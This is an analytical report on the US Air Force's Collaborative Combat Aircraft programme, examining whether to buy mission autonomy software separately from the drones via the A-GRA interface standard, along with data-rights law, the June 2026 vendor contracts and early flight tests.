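Translation can be awkward even between well-documented standards. Dimarogonas and colleagues describe a study in which MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared UCI with the Army's Variable Message Format and found that one UCI message sometimes became several Army messages. Message size also depended heavily on encoding. An Army message took up 2,577 bytes as human-readable text and 47 bytes in a fixed binary format. The laboratory found the extra size harmless on a fast wired network, but a set of messages could take several seconds to send over a slow radio network such as Link 16, which many American combat aircraft use.

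The Air Force is addressing this with UCI 3.0, which was still in development in June 2026. Open Arsenal had published version 2.5 that January. The new version will have a *core message set* for mission-level command and control and will move other messages into "Warfighter Profiles", presumably packages for particular kinds of mission. Two aircraft that share only the core should be able to exchange basic orders without a translator. For its wider network, the Air Force plans to wrap each UCI message in additional data that other systems can interpret.

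If the core set of messages is too small, programmes will have to put important orders in profiles or extensions, and the dialects will return. Programmes will also have a reason to depart from the standard if the core is so large that they must support messages they never use. The RAND team recommended several versions of a standard, each suited to different networks and computers, as long as systems could fall back on a simpler version that they all supported. A common core with optional profiles is close to that advice.

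A new version also doesn't by itself help aircraft that use an older one. Liu and Noble's priorities for UCI include automatic message translation as well as the 3.0 release, so they evidently expect to need translators for some time.

### Evidence that common interfaces work

The Air Force's most specific claim of savings is for weapon integration. Liu and Noble estimate that UAI cuts the time needed to integrate a weapon with an aircraft from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about $22 million. Software development accounts for $19 million and 4.5 years of the savings, writing the interface documents for $2 million and one year, and laboratory integration for $1 million and six months.

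These figures plausibly explain where the savings come from, but they are weak evidence of how large the savings are. Liu and Noble do not name the weapons or aircraft they compared, or explain their method. Adding up the time savings assumes that the tasks happen one after another, but some could overlap. The estimate also omits the cost of making an aircraft compatible with UAI, which pays off only if the aircraft later receives enough new weapons.

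The result may not carry over to mission autonomy either. A weapon needs a fairly limited set of data and commands before release, but mission autonomy exchanges messages with the rest of the aircraft throughout the flight. Its performance also depends heavily on how the aircraft flies.

Companies can find it hard to meet a common specification, as conformance tests for DLOS show. DLOS is an Air Force communications project that includes new antennas, encryption units and ground stations. By June 2026, BAE Systems and L3Harris had each passed 13 of the 14 tests, Northrop Grumman had passed 10 and Lockheed Martin 9. RTX claimed to have passed all 14, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory had not finished verifying the claim. The tests used only the first of three sets of parameters.

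All five are large, experienced defence contractors, so the gaps suggest that a company can have the specification and still struggle to build a compliant product. However, the scores come from the middle of development, and conformance testing is meant to find such faults early. The scores are also for radio software, so they don't measure compliance with A-GRA.

Fully compliant products can still differ greatly in performance. Dimarogonas and colleagues report that when the Air Force Research Laboratory tested different versions of the OMS abstraction layer, message delays varied by about a factor of ten. A buyer therefore needs to test a compliant product's speed as well as its messages.

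### What the law requires

Section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a *modular open system approach* in major defence programmes that received approval after 1 January 2019 to enter early or full-scale development. In 2021 Congress extended the requirement to other defence programmes, so it applies to CCA whatever the programme's formal category. The law requires this approach only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves officials considerable discretion. An official of the Government Accountability Office has said that adoption is lagging, according to Defense Daily.

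The law requires a programme to divide its system into parts with defined interfaces, so that the government can add, remove or replace parts over the system's life. The programme must also verify the interfaces. The interfaces can follow a widely supported standard if a suitable one exists. Otherwise the contractor can deliver a machine-readable description of the interface, an explanation of what each field means, and a definition of how the interface relates to existing standards.

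The law therefore lets contractors use interfaces that differ from the common standards, provided they document them well enough for someone else to write translation software. Congress also ordered an evaluation of whether such software from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency could make strict adherence to those standards unnecessary. The provision appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs*.

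In December 2024 Congress amended the law to give the Secretary of Defense one year to publish the standards that contracts use for modular systems, with exceptions that the Secretary can approve. The Air Force published A-GRA and AMS GRA about seven months after that deadline and did not say in its announcement whether either had an exception.

In December 2025 Congress changed what the military departments must do about major system interfaces. They previously had to use commercial and other consensus standards for them as far as practicable. They must now define the interfaces adequately and make sure that they come with the documents a third party needs to integrate its own components, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*.

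A competitor also needs permission to use the documents. The U.S. Code's *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data* gives the government *government purpose rights* in technical data about modular interfaces, even if a company paid for all of the interface's development. These rights let the government share the data with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial use. The government has to identify the interface in both the solicitation and the contract, and negotiate reasonable compensation if the company paid for all of the development. The Secretary can also agree to different rights.

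These rights cover only the interface. Under them, the Air Force could give a rival the details of how Hivemind connects to an aircraft, but not the tactics that Shield AI developed at its own expense.

Bills for fiscal year 2027 would strengthen the government's position. The House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment that would let the Pentagon obtain government purpose rights by default in any technical data or software, unless the contractor provides evidence that it needs tighter restrictions, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would also make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. Under the House wording, a mission autonomy vendor might have to defend its control over its product's internal workings as well as the interface.

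## The case for buying the software separately, and the contracts that do it

The data rights that federal law gives the government usually extend no further than a product's interface, so the Air Force cannot expect to rewrite a mission autonomy vendor's tactics itself. It can replace the vendor if another company has software ready to run on the same aircraft. In June 2026 it signed contracts that keep that option open for six years.

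### The Air Force's argument

If several products can run on one aircraft, the Air Force can refuse a high price or a late upgrade and buy from someone else. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said in the Air Force's February 2026 statement that work with several partners proved it was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". This was a strong claim, because the Air Force had then paired each product with only one aircraft.

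Buying the software separately also opens the work to companies that have good combat software but no jet. Under a single contract for the whole system, they would have to persuade an aircraft maker to hire them as subcontractors. Collins and Shield AI were not among the five companies that the Air Force considered for the Increment 1 aircraft, yet both won money in the first round of the software competition.

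The Air Force also expects to upgrade the whole fleet at once. If the FQ-42A and FQ-44A run the same mission autonomy, a vendor can write a new tactic once and send it to both. If each aircraft maker supplied its own software, both companies would have to write the tactic, and the two jets might react differently to the same threat.

Fleet-wide upgrades are easiest when every aircraft runs the same product, but the Air Force has bargaining power only if it can turn to other products. It tries to get both advantages by contracting with one primary provider and keeping five other companies in reserve.

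The last argument for buying the software separately is that pilots should not have to learn a new way of giving orders for each kind of CCA. The Air Force has agreed with the Navy, the Marine Corps and US Special Operations Command on a common baseline for autonomy, the reference architecture and the datalink, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). It wrote the baseline into the contract requirements. It is also holding a separate competition for command and control, so different companies may supply the tactics and the controller's equipment.

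### What happened with the F-35

The Air Force's fear of vendor lock comes largely from the F-35. The Pentagon launched that programme when it favoured Total System Performance, an approach in which the winning contractor kept responsibility for an aircraft throughout its life. The government did not obtain rights to all the data it needed to maintain the jet. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called this a "serious mistake" and said the approach created a "perpetual monopoly", according to Military Times' *US Air Force wants to avoid F-35 mistakes on sixth-gen fighter* (2023). For the next fighter, he wanted the government to have access to the intellectual property it needed, and a modular design that would let it bring in new suppliers.

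The F-35 programme has been slow in trying to recover, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO recommended an intellectual property strategy for the jet in 2014, but the programme did not release one until July 2025. In March 2025 the programme was still buying an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts. The official copies of data it receives are often out of date, so it pays for access to the contractor's own systems, GAO reported in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025).

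Other programmes have similar trouble. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter tried for more than a decade to obtain the data rights for some radio frequency cables. Only one company can make the cables, and the maintainers have resorted to taking them from grounded aircraft. Half of the more than 200 programmes surveyed by the Pentagon reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive buying and in-house maintenance. Nearly half said contractors had asked an unreasonable price for the data or licences. Pentagon specialists told GAO that programmes have the most leverage early in acquisition, which supports the Air Force's decision to impose A-GRA before choosing a winner.

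Missing data explains only some of the F-35's problems. The share of time that the jets could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The programme office also blamed shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion. Its recovery plan will cost an extra $13.7 billion but does not address the military's lack of access to the contractors' technical data, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* noted.

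The F-35 is also an imperfect precedent for the CCA software contracts, because the F-35 dispute is mainly about how to repair the aircraft. A-GRA lets the Air Force replace the company that writes an FQ-42A's tactics, but only General Atomics makes the FQ-42A. The Air Force's June announcement contains no terms for repair data on either airframe. The Air Force has some leverage because it can shift new orders between General Atomics and Anduril, but it doesn't intend to let other companies compete to build Increment 1 aircraft. Its protection against vendor lock may therefore be weakest for the aircraft themselves.

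Buying the software separately avoids one problem with Kendall's remedy. GAO warned that if a programme demands more data rights than it needs, contractors may raise their prices or refuse to bid. The Air Force has less need to buy the rights to what is inside a vendor's product if it can replace the whole product.

### The arithmetic of a common interface

If *m* software products have to work on *n* types of aircraft and there is no standard, engineers have to integrate each product with each aircraft, which takes *m* × *n* integrations. A standard reduces the number to *m* + *n*, because each product and each aircraft needs only one connection to it.

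| Software products | Aircraft types | Separate integrations | Connections to a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The saving grows with the number of aircraft types. If the Air Force had six software products and five types of aircraft, adding a sixth type would require six new integrations without a standard but only one new connection with it.

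For Increment 1 alone, the saving is small. Linking the three companies with first-round funding to the two aircraft takes five connections through A-GRA instead of six direct integrations. If the Air Force had wanted only one company's software on both jets, direct integration would have taken fewer connections. By this count, A-GRA saves work mainly if the Air Force buys more types of aircraft or often changes its software. More types are likely. Nine companies have early contracts for Increment 2, the next batch of CCA, and up to six designs could move ahead, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman effort*. The Air Force may still buy only one or two.

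This count assumes that every job takes the same effort and that any two products that meet the standard will work together at once. In practice, a vendor still has to adjust its tactics to the way each aircraft turns and accelerates, and somebody has to test the combination. The government also has to write and maintain the standard. With these costs included, the standard is cheaper when

S + b(m + n) + tmn < amn

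where S is the cost of the standard itself, b is the cost of one connection to it, t is the work that each pairing still needs, and a is the cost of one direct integration.

As an invented example, suppose that integrating one software product directly with one aircraft takes ten months of an engineering team's time. Developing a standard takes 20 months, connecting each product or aircraft to it takes ten, and adjusting and testing each pairing takes another four. Six products on five aircraft would then take 250 months with the standard and 300 without it. On two aircraft, the same products would take 148 months with the standard and 120 without it. If adjustment and testing took one month per pairing instead of four, the two-aircraft total with the standard would fall to 112 months, less than direct integration would take.

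For a small number of aircraft, the result depends heavily on how much work remains after both sides have met the standard, and flight tests provide some evidence on this. The formula also leaves out revisions to A-GRA, which may require changes to every connected product, and the effect of competition on price. If competition made the licences cheaper, the Air Force could spend more on integration and still save money overall.

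### A selection made in secret

The Air Force publicised the aircraft competition from the start but kept the software competition largely hidden. In July 2024, officials declined to name the five companies working on mission autonomy. The next news came in September 2025, when Aviation Week reported that Collins and Shield AI had been selected to move forward. The Air Force did not confirm this until 12 February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

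The Air Force had made the decision much earlier. Anduril learned in mid-2025 that the Air Force had passed it over for further prototype work, according to the company's account in Prus's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. So for at least half a year, the Air Force announced flights by the two jets without disclosing who was writing the software that would direct them. The February statement did not explain why Collins and Shield AI had won, so outsiders could not judge whether they had won through better tactics, lower prices or something else.

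### The competitors

**Collins Aerospace** told FlightGlobal that it has developed its Sidekick software for more than ten years, much of that time on classified work, and has flown it on three or four different systems. Sidekick may therefore have a long record, but there is little public information about it from before its first flight on the YFQ-42A in February 2026.

**Shield AI**, founded in 2015 with venture capital, had flown its Hivemind software on General Atomics' MQ-20 drone, the Navy's BQM-177 target drone and an Airbus H145 helicopter before it began CCA flights. These varied aircraft support the company's claim that Hivemind is not tied to one airframe, although flying a helicopter requires none of the tactics of air combat. According to Shield AI (2026), its work under the June contract will focus on behaviours in which several aircraft cooperate under human supervision. Christian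 Gutierrez, who runs the Hivemind business, told FlightGlobal that there was "still a lot that has to be learned" about mission planning, command and control, and debriefing.

**Anduril** has one team for the YFQ-44A and its flight autonomy and another for its mission autonomy product, Lattice. Anduril says it needed to test the earlier version of Lattice faster, explain the software's actions more clearly, and make it behave in ways that felt natural to military pilots. The company rebuilt the product with its own money and increased its spending after the mid-2025 rejection. It hired former fighter pilots and weapons school instructors, and expanded simulations that run faster than real time. The new version first flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February 2026. "We have won contracts and lost them," the company said after the June award, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General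 Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026).

Anduril's return is good evidence for the Air Force's approach, because a contract for the whole system would probably have shut out the loser for much longer. But Anduril had enough money to pay for the rebuild, and it flew the result on a jet it had built itself. A smaller software company without that money or its own jet would find it much harder to come back.

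**General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman** are the other three eligible companies. None received first-round funding, and only General Atomics among them is building aircraft for Increment 1. Northrop Grumman had paid for its own aircraft, which the Air Force did not select, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*. The government failed to obtain the F-35 data from Lockheed Martin. The company's eligibility suggests that the Air Force is relying on the contract terms and the common interface, not on the choice of company, to prevent another monopoly.

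### How the June 2026 contracts work

The Air Force gave all six companies a six-year baseline contract that requires them to keep their products compliant with A-GRA throughout. The contract guarantees little income, but it lets the Air Force order software licences from a company when it wants them, and it makes the company eligible for other work, such as a future command-and-control project.

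The Air Force then awarded production options to three of the six: Anduril, Collins and Shield AI. It said it based the awards on the companies' ability to meet demanding schedule and affordability requirements. The announcement did not mention the products' combat effectiveness.

Each of the three received a six-month contract to bring its software as close as possible to the standard for *initial operational capability*, the point at which the Air Force considers a system ready for its first operational use. The Air Force will then assess their progress and keep one or two of them for another six months. Any company it keeps must reach the standard by the end of that second period, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force plans to choose the primary provider by summer 2027.

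By early December 2026 the Air Force had not announced the result of the first phase. The middle of that month would be six months after the contract announcement of 17 June. Both aircraft are also due to take part in a December exercise called Emerald Flag. The Air Force has declined to discuss its test plans and promises only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the exercise will affect the choice of software.

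If the Air Force keeps two companies, they will compete until the final decision. If it keeps only one, that company will become the only funded candidate for primary provider about half a year before that decision, and the Air Force will lose some of its leverage just as the company finishes the product.

Helfrich told DefenseScoop that at about the three-year point, the Air Force plans a "large-scale fly-off" of the mission autonomy that the pool's companies then offer. It will use the results to decide whether to stay with the winner chosen in summer 2027. If the three years run from the June 2026 awards, the fly-off will take place around mid-2029, when the Air Force should be well on its way to its target of more than 150 aircraft. Changing suppliers then would affect aircraft already in the fleet and the pilots who had trained with them.

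The Air Force can order licences from any of the six companies at any time during the contracts, without waiting for the fly-off. If the primary provider's software proved poor at electronic warfare, for example, the Air Force could license another company's product for the aircraft assigned to that mission. This option is useful only if the other companies keep their products up to date, possibly at their own expense, and that is one of the main objections to choosing a single winner.

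The baseline contracts will expire around mid-2032. In 2024 the Air Force planned to field at least 1,000 CCA by the late 2030s, as Albon reported, so it will probably need a new competition or an extension to cover the later aircraft. The June announcement does not describe any way for a seventh company to join before the contracts expire. A start-up with a promising product may therefore be unable to compete for several years, unless one of the six companies takes it on as a supplier.

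### A licence fee that depends on performance

The Air Force pays for mission autonomy through licences, and how much the vendor receives will depend on feedback from operators and performance in combat. It will pay the full fee only if the vendor provides "a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". The Air Force calls this an "award fee exposure strategy" and describes it as the first of its kind.

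This gives the vendor a reason to keep improving its product after delivery. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of the fee is at risk, which the Air Force did not disclose in its announcement. Suppose a licence costs $1 million per aircraft per year, the Air Force has 150 aircraft, and 30 percent of the fee depends on a score between 0 and 1. The vendor then has $45 million a year at risk, and raising its score from 0.6 to 0.8 earns it another $9 million, enough to pay for a sizeable team of engineers. If only 5 percent of the fee were at risk, the same improvement would bring in $1.5 million, and the vendor might reasonably spend its effort elsewhere.

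No CCA has yet fought, so in peacetime the Air Force will presumably have to judge "combat performance" from exercises and simulations. Vendors will have a reason to tune their software to those tests, and tactics that win a familiar exercise may fail against an enemy who behaves differently. The Air Force can reduce this risk by changing the scenarios often and keeping some secret.

Operator feedback could correct for some of the weaknesses in test scores. A pilot may notice that a CCA wins simulated fights but keeps crossing in front of the fighter or sends a distracting number of reports. But pilots may also mark down a good tactic because it is unfamiliar. A vendor that depends on their approval might make its software fly like a human wingman even where a machine could do better. Anduril's effort to make Lattice feel natural to pilots could help them trust it, but could also limit it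 in this way.

Disputes over blame are likely because the software vendor controls only part of the aircraft. If a CCA loses an exercise because its radar found the opponent too late, the software company will object to losing money over another company's sensor. Logs of the A-GRA messages would record when the radar reported the contact and what the mission autonomy ordered next, which could settle some of these disputes.

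The F-35 programme office paid contractors incentive fees that depended partly on how often the jets were ready for all their missions. GAO found that the incentives did not achieve the readiness goals, in part because the office paid for performance that did not align with the services' requirements. To avoid the same result, the Air Force would have to set the score required for a full CCA licence fee at the level its squadrons need, and withhold money from a vendor that misses it even when no replacement is ready.

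## The case for keeping aircraft and software together

A performance-based fee works best when the company that earns it controls the whole product, but a CCA software vendor often controls only part of it. A single company that built both the jet and its tactics software could design each to suit the other, and would be solely responsible for how they performed.

No engineer, company or analyst appears to have argued publicly that the Air Force should have bought CCA aircraft and software together. The companies that might do so hold or want contracts under the present arrangement. Anduril wrote in February 2026 that flying two vendors' software on one jet "validates the program's approach to acquisition". In Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones*, the analyst Jon Hemler also approves of the split and credits the programme with bringing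 newer companies into a market that a few large ones once dominated. The case for keeping aircraft and software together therefore rests mostly on general engineering arguments and on the reasons officials in other programmes have given for rejecting modular designs.

### Programmes that rejected modular designs

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) gives several officials' reasons for rejecting modular designs. The Air Force at first wanted a modular radar for the B-52 bomber, but then decided to save money by adapting one already in production. The programme office dropped the idea of making that radar modular after estimating that the change would cost $40 million to $60 million and might delay it. The radar still fell ten months behind schedule, partly because of failed tests. The Space Force rejected a modular design for a pair of weather satellites because upgrading them after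 launch would cost too much.

Modularity takes time and money at the start and is worthwhile only if somebody later replaces the parts. CCA are good candidates by that test because the Air Force imposed A-GRA early and expects to change the mission software often.

The Navy kept a proprietary design for its new anti-radar missile, citing a lack of funds. The Air Force is modifying the same missile to attack other targets, and its acquisition leaders insisted on a modular version. Officials told GAO that they expected this to make development slower and more expensive but later changes much quicker and cheaper. GAO had no upgrade results to compare.

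### Tactics that depend on the aircraft

When flight autonomy accepts a turn, it confirms that the aircraft can fly it safely. The turn may still be a bad one. A hard turn costs speed, and a slow aircraft gives its missiles less range and is easier to hit. In a level turn at full thrust, the aircraft's speed changes at the rate

a = g(t − d − kn²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load in multiples of the aircraft's weight. The other terms are fractions of that weight: t is the thrust, d is the drag that does not depend on lift, and k is the drag from producing lift in straight flight.

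Two hypothetical jets both have a thrust of 0.35 and a basic drag of 0.08, but k is 0.04 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Both reverse course at 3 g from 250 metres per second, which takes about 28 seconds. The first jet loses roughly 25 metres per second, a tenth of its speed, while the second has thrust to spare. The first jet could hold its speed only by turning at about 2.6 g or less. Flight autonomy would accept the 3 g turn on both jets, so mission autonomy that had only the load limits would not detect the difference until after it had commanded the turn.

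According to Forecast International, the FQ-42A has an internal weapons bay, while the FQ-44A carries its weapons externally. External missiles add drag and usually make an aircraft easier to detect by radar, and both effects shrink as the aircraft fires them. Software that treated the two jets alike would fail to use some of each one's strengths.

The counterargument is that engineers can still share what they know when they use a standard interface. A vendor can build a performance model of each aircraft, and the flight autonomy can report changes during flight. Anduril said its engineers worked with Shield AI's for several months to fit Hivemind to the YFQ-44A, first in simulations and then in tests with the hardware. It called the integration "a significant technical endeavor" and credited A-GRA with speeding it up.

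That account supports both sides, because two competing companies made the combination work but still needed a joint effort to do it, even with the standard. The arrangement also requires the aircraft maker to share data on drag, engine response and radar visibility, which it may not want a competitor to have.

### Responsibility for failures

After its prototype crashed in April 2026, General Atomics traced the fault to its own autopilot and corrected it. A failure involving both one company's aircraft and another's software would be harder to resolve. No such CCA failure is public, so this objection also rests on general reasoning.

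Suppose that during a hard manoeuvre the flight autonomy reports the aircraft's position half a second late. At 250 metres per second, the reported position is wrong by 125 metres. The mission autonomy treats it as current and plans a path that crosses close behind an F-22, and the two aircraft nearly collide. The aircraft maker points out that the standard set no limit on the delay, while the software vendor replies that it was not required to check for one. If both are right, the gap is in the standard, which the Air Force owns.

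A company that designed both programs could not make either excuse. It might still blame a subcontractor, but it would have to settle that dispute itself, and the Air Force would deal with only one firm.

The Air Force has partly addressed this by making the aircraft maker responsible for installing the mission autonomy. The maker also keeps the flight autonomy, so one company remains responsible for most of the faults that could bring the aircraft down. But the maker is also responsible for integrating a product whose internal workings belong to another firm. The Air Force's June announcement contains no terms on who pays for an accident or who investigates when the two companies disagree.

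### Whether the government can maintain the standard

A company that owns both sides of an interface can change it as soon as its engineers agree. If a new CCA tactic needs a message that A-GRA lacks, the vendor has to either wait for the government to revise the standard or add a private message of its own, which is how UCI came to have dialects. The Air Force therefore needs enough engineers to keep up with its vendors for as long as the aircraft fly.

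GAO found reasons to doubt that the Air Force will have the experts and funding it needs for modular designs. Air Force Materiel Command asked for money to hire experts who would help programmes with these designs, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense rejected the request in favour of other priorities. The Air Force itself proposed ending funding for its department-wide work on technical architectures in its fiscal 2025 budget. In the budget documents, it warned that without such architectures it would go on acquiring "singular systems". GAO did not say whether any of this money supported A-GRA.

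Staffing has since become harder across the Pentagon. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 40 of 48 programmes reported workforce problems. One had lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. The report does not assess CCA individually.

The Air Force's list of unfinished work on A-GRA gives some idea of the load. On 15 June 2026, two days before the service announced the production contracts, Liu and Noble set out these priorities for the next phase:

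- clearing the "tech debt" in something called ASK 6.0, apparently a starter kit for developers
- closing "high-priority gaps", which they did not itemise
- maturing "advanced capabilities", also unnamed
- maintaining the public release and the related UCI messages
- making the reference implementation comply with A-GRA 6.0

The group also wanted flight tests to cover carrier operations at night or in bad weather, a Navy need. It had separate priorities for four other standards.

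A standard still in development will always have a list like this, and the list alone does not show that A-GRA is unfit for use. The unnamed gaps matter more, because outsiders cannot tell whether they involve minor conveniences or messages that a CCA needs in combat.

Each revision also creates work for companies that have already built to the previous version. Officials developing an Army helicopter engine and an Air Force nuclear cruise missile told GAO that the hardest part of modular design was responding to changes in policy and standards after they had begun verifying their designs. Six CCA software vendors have promised to stay compliant with A-GRA for six years, so they will face the same problem repeatedly.

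Programme officials warned GAO that adversaries could study public interfaces for weaknesses to exploit in a cyberattack. By publishing A-GRA in July 2026, the Air Force also created the need to watch for such weaknesses and correct them.

The Air Force already maintains a comparable standard for air-launched weapons. Its weapons directorate requires all new programmes to use that standard, and supplies standard contract wording and tools for checking the interfaces. Some companies now offer the Navy weapons built to it without being asked. A missile's interfaces are simpler than those of software acting as a tactical pilot, but the example suggests that maintaining such a standard is manageable when the service pays for the work. The Air Force would still need government engineers if it bought the aircraft and its software from one company. The F-35 programme office had a single main contractor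 and still struggled to obtain the data it needed.

### What the auditors found

GAO favours modular designs but criticises how badly the Pentagon has planned for them. For its January 2025 report, it reviewed 20 programmes, not including CCA, that had started after Congress began to require a modular approach. Fourteen said they were using it to at least some extent.

None of the 20 had formally compared the costs with the benefits. When GAO asked for any such analysis, officials could provide only two. A consultant wrote one for the Army, which had not validated it, and the other came from a graduate programme.

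Most of the 14 had also left required elements out of their plans. Only four of the programmes GAO reviewed had told bidders which major components the government wanted to be able to replace. A programme that sets those boundaries late must pay for redesign or give up some of the benefit. The Air Force avoided this mistake with CCA, at least for mission autonomy, by setting the boundary before it chose the aircraft. Whether it also compared costs and benefits for CCA is not public.

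The Pentagon agreed with all 14 of GAO's recommendations. By August 2026 GAO counted three as implemented:

| Recipient | Recommendations | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Air Force | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Army | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Navy | 4 | 1 | 3 |

All three completed items were guidance documents. The Air Force expects to finish its four items by March 2027, a few months before it plans to choose the primary provider. These four include working out what staff and money modular designs need, and coordinating the designs across programmes.

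GAO had also asked for a method of estimating costs and benefits. A Pentagon representative said in June 2026 that the department was not pursuing one and was focusing on including modular designs in its contract solicitations. GAO replied that this would not ensure that a programme's design reflected its particular costs and benefits. Without such figures, neither the Air Force nor its critics can prove whether separation saves money.

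### One winner in place of many

The Air Force wants one primary provider for Increment 1, and that company could gain some of the power that A-GRA was supposed to deny any single vendor. Its software will fly with squadrons every week, and the company will collect their complaints and fix faults while other vendors work mainly in simulation or on borrowed aircraft. If the fly-off is in mid-2029, the primary provider will have had this advantage for about two years.

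Switching will also cost money, because the Air Force would have to test the new product and retrain pilots who had learned how the old one behaves. If a rival would charge r per aircraft per year, the provider can charge up to

p = r + C / (Ny)

before a switch pays for itself, where C is the cost of switching, N is the number of aircraft and y is the number of years the Air Force expects to use the replacement. With an invented switching cost of $60 million, 150 aircraft and three years, the provider could charge about $133,000 more than its rival for each aircraft. With one year left, it could charge $400,000 more. The Air Force's bargaining position would therefore weaken towards the end of the six-year contracts unless it could extend them. A-GRA reduces the engineering part of C, but it does little about retraining.

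Colonel Helfrich answered this concern by pointing to the pool of six companies, in a call with reporters that Breaking Defense covered. The contracts let the Air Force change vendors, but they can't ensure that a good alternative exists. They require the other five companies to keep up with A-GRA, but a product can meet every message requirement while its tactics become outdated. The Air Force could guard against this by licensing a second product for a small part of the fleet, which would give another vendor some income and regular contact with pilots, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

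Even so, the objection is a weak argument for a combined contract. If one company supplied both the aircraft and the software, the Air Force would depend on it from the start, rather than perhaps coming to depend on a primary provider over several years.

### Anduril as aircraft maker and competitor

Anduril comes closest to being the integrated supplier that critics of separation would prefer. In February 2026 it was helping Shield AI fly Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, and four months later Hivemind was competing with Anduril's own Lattice for a contract.

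Anduril has an advantage because its software engineers can ask colleagues how the jet behaves and test ideas on an aircraft their company operates. Anduril plans regular flights to test Lattice across the aircraft's full range of conditions, according to Prus. Shield AI needs Anduril's cooperation to fly its software on the same jet.

The integration work creates the conflict of interest. Engineers who install Hivemind may learn about its faults and methods, and Anduril would gain commercially if a problem affecting only Hivemind took a long time to fix. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Anduril reported that Hivemind performed as expected, and Shield AI also won first-round funding.

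Anduril also has reasons to treat other companies' software fairly. The Air Force will divide aircraft orders partly according to how well each manufacturer delivers, and a jet that ran only its maker's software properly would reflect badly on that maker. Anduril's own software, Lattice, also has to work on the FQ-42A, which General Atomics knows better. General Atomics is in a similar position, since its aircraft hosts Collins's software and it belongs to the pool, but it has no first-round funding for a software product of its own.

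Some safeguards are public. Every vendor must comply with A-GRA and be able to fly both aircraft in simulation, and the published test harness lets a vendor show that its messages are correct. Anduril says that separate teams handle the aircraft and Lattice. But the Air Force has not published any rule on what those teams may tell each other, whether competing vendors get equal data and flight time, or who decides whether a fault lies in the software or the jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* reported that Anduril declined to say whether it was among the five original software companies, so for a time outsiders could not tell that a conflict of interest might exist.

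### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that compliant software loads quickly onto a new aircraft, but they disagree about how much more work it needs to perform as well in combat there as it did on the old one. A fair test would be to take a product that already performs well on one CCA and count the engineering hours needed to match that performance on the other.

The two sides disagree about how much re-approval can be avoided by isolating mission software from flight software, since the mission software still directs the aircraft. Critics can also point out that isolation does not require two suppliers. One company could put the same barrier between its own flight and mission software, as Anduril does when Lattice flies on the FQ-44A. If updates do turn out to need less re-approval, it will be because of the barrier, and the Air Force will need other reasons to buy the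 two kinds of software separately.

The remaining disagreement is about speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Helfrich told a February 2026 panel that the programme's structure would let it respond to operators "every single day". An integrated supplier could change the tactics, the autopilot and the messages between them in one release, without waiting for a new version of A-GRA. But it would have less reason to hurry, because no competitor would be ready to replace it. The useful measure is the time from a pilot's request to approved software on a squadron's aircraft, and the Air Force has not yet published that figure for CCA.

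## What flight tests show about moving software between aircraft

The Air Force has not published how long a software change takes to reach a squadron, but its test flights offer some evidence on an earlier step, getting one company's mission autonomy to work on another company's jet. A successful flight can support three different claims, and public statements often combine them. The first is that the software and the aircraft exchanged valid messages through A-GRA. The second is that the aircraft performed a useful behaviour, such as a patrol. The third and most ambitious is that engineers *ported* the software (moved it to a new aircraft) quickly and cheaply.

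None of these claims proves the next. For example, a jet's patrolling well after two years of engineering is not evidence that porting takes little work. The Air Force can replace a vendor whenever it wants only if all three claims are true.

### Which pairs have flown

Most of the public accounts come from the companies involved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) relayed General Atomics' description of the first Sidekick flight on a CCA. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) described the first Hivemind flight on a CCA. For other aircraft, Janes relayed a Navy announcement, and Open Arsenal summarised a trade press report on Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ.

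| Aircraft | Mission software | First reported flight | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A | Sidekick | Early February 2026 | General Atomics, in The Aviationist |
| YFQ-42A | Hivemind | Simulation only | Shield AI, in Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| YFQ-42A | Lattice | None | |
| YFQ-44A | Hivemind | 24 February 2026 | Shield AI, Anduril and the Air Force |
| YFQ-44A | Lattice | 24 February 2026 | Anduril |
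| YFQ-44A | Sidekick | None | |
| BQM-177A target drone | Hivemind | 5 August 2025 | The Navy, in Janes |
| MQ-20 Avenger | Hivemind | Before mid-February 2026 | The Aviationist |
| Talon IQ | Hivemind and Northrop's Prism | 2026 | Open Arsenal |

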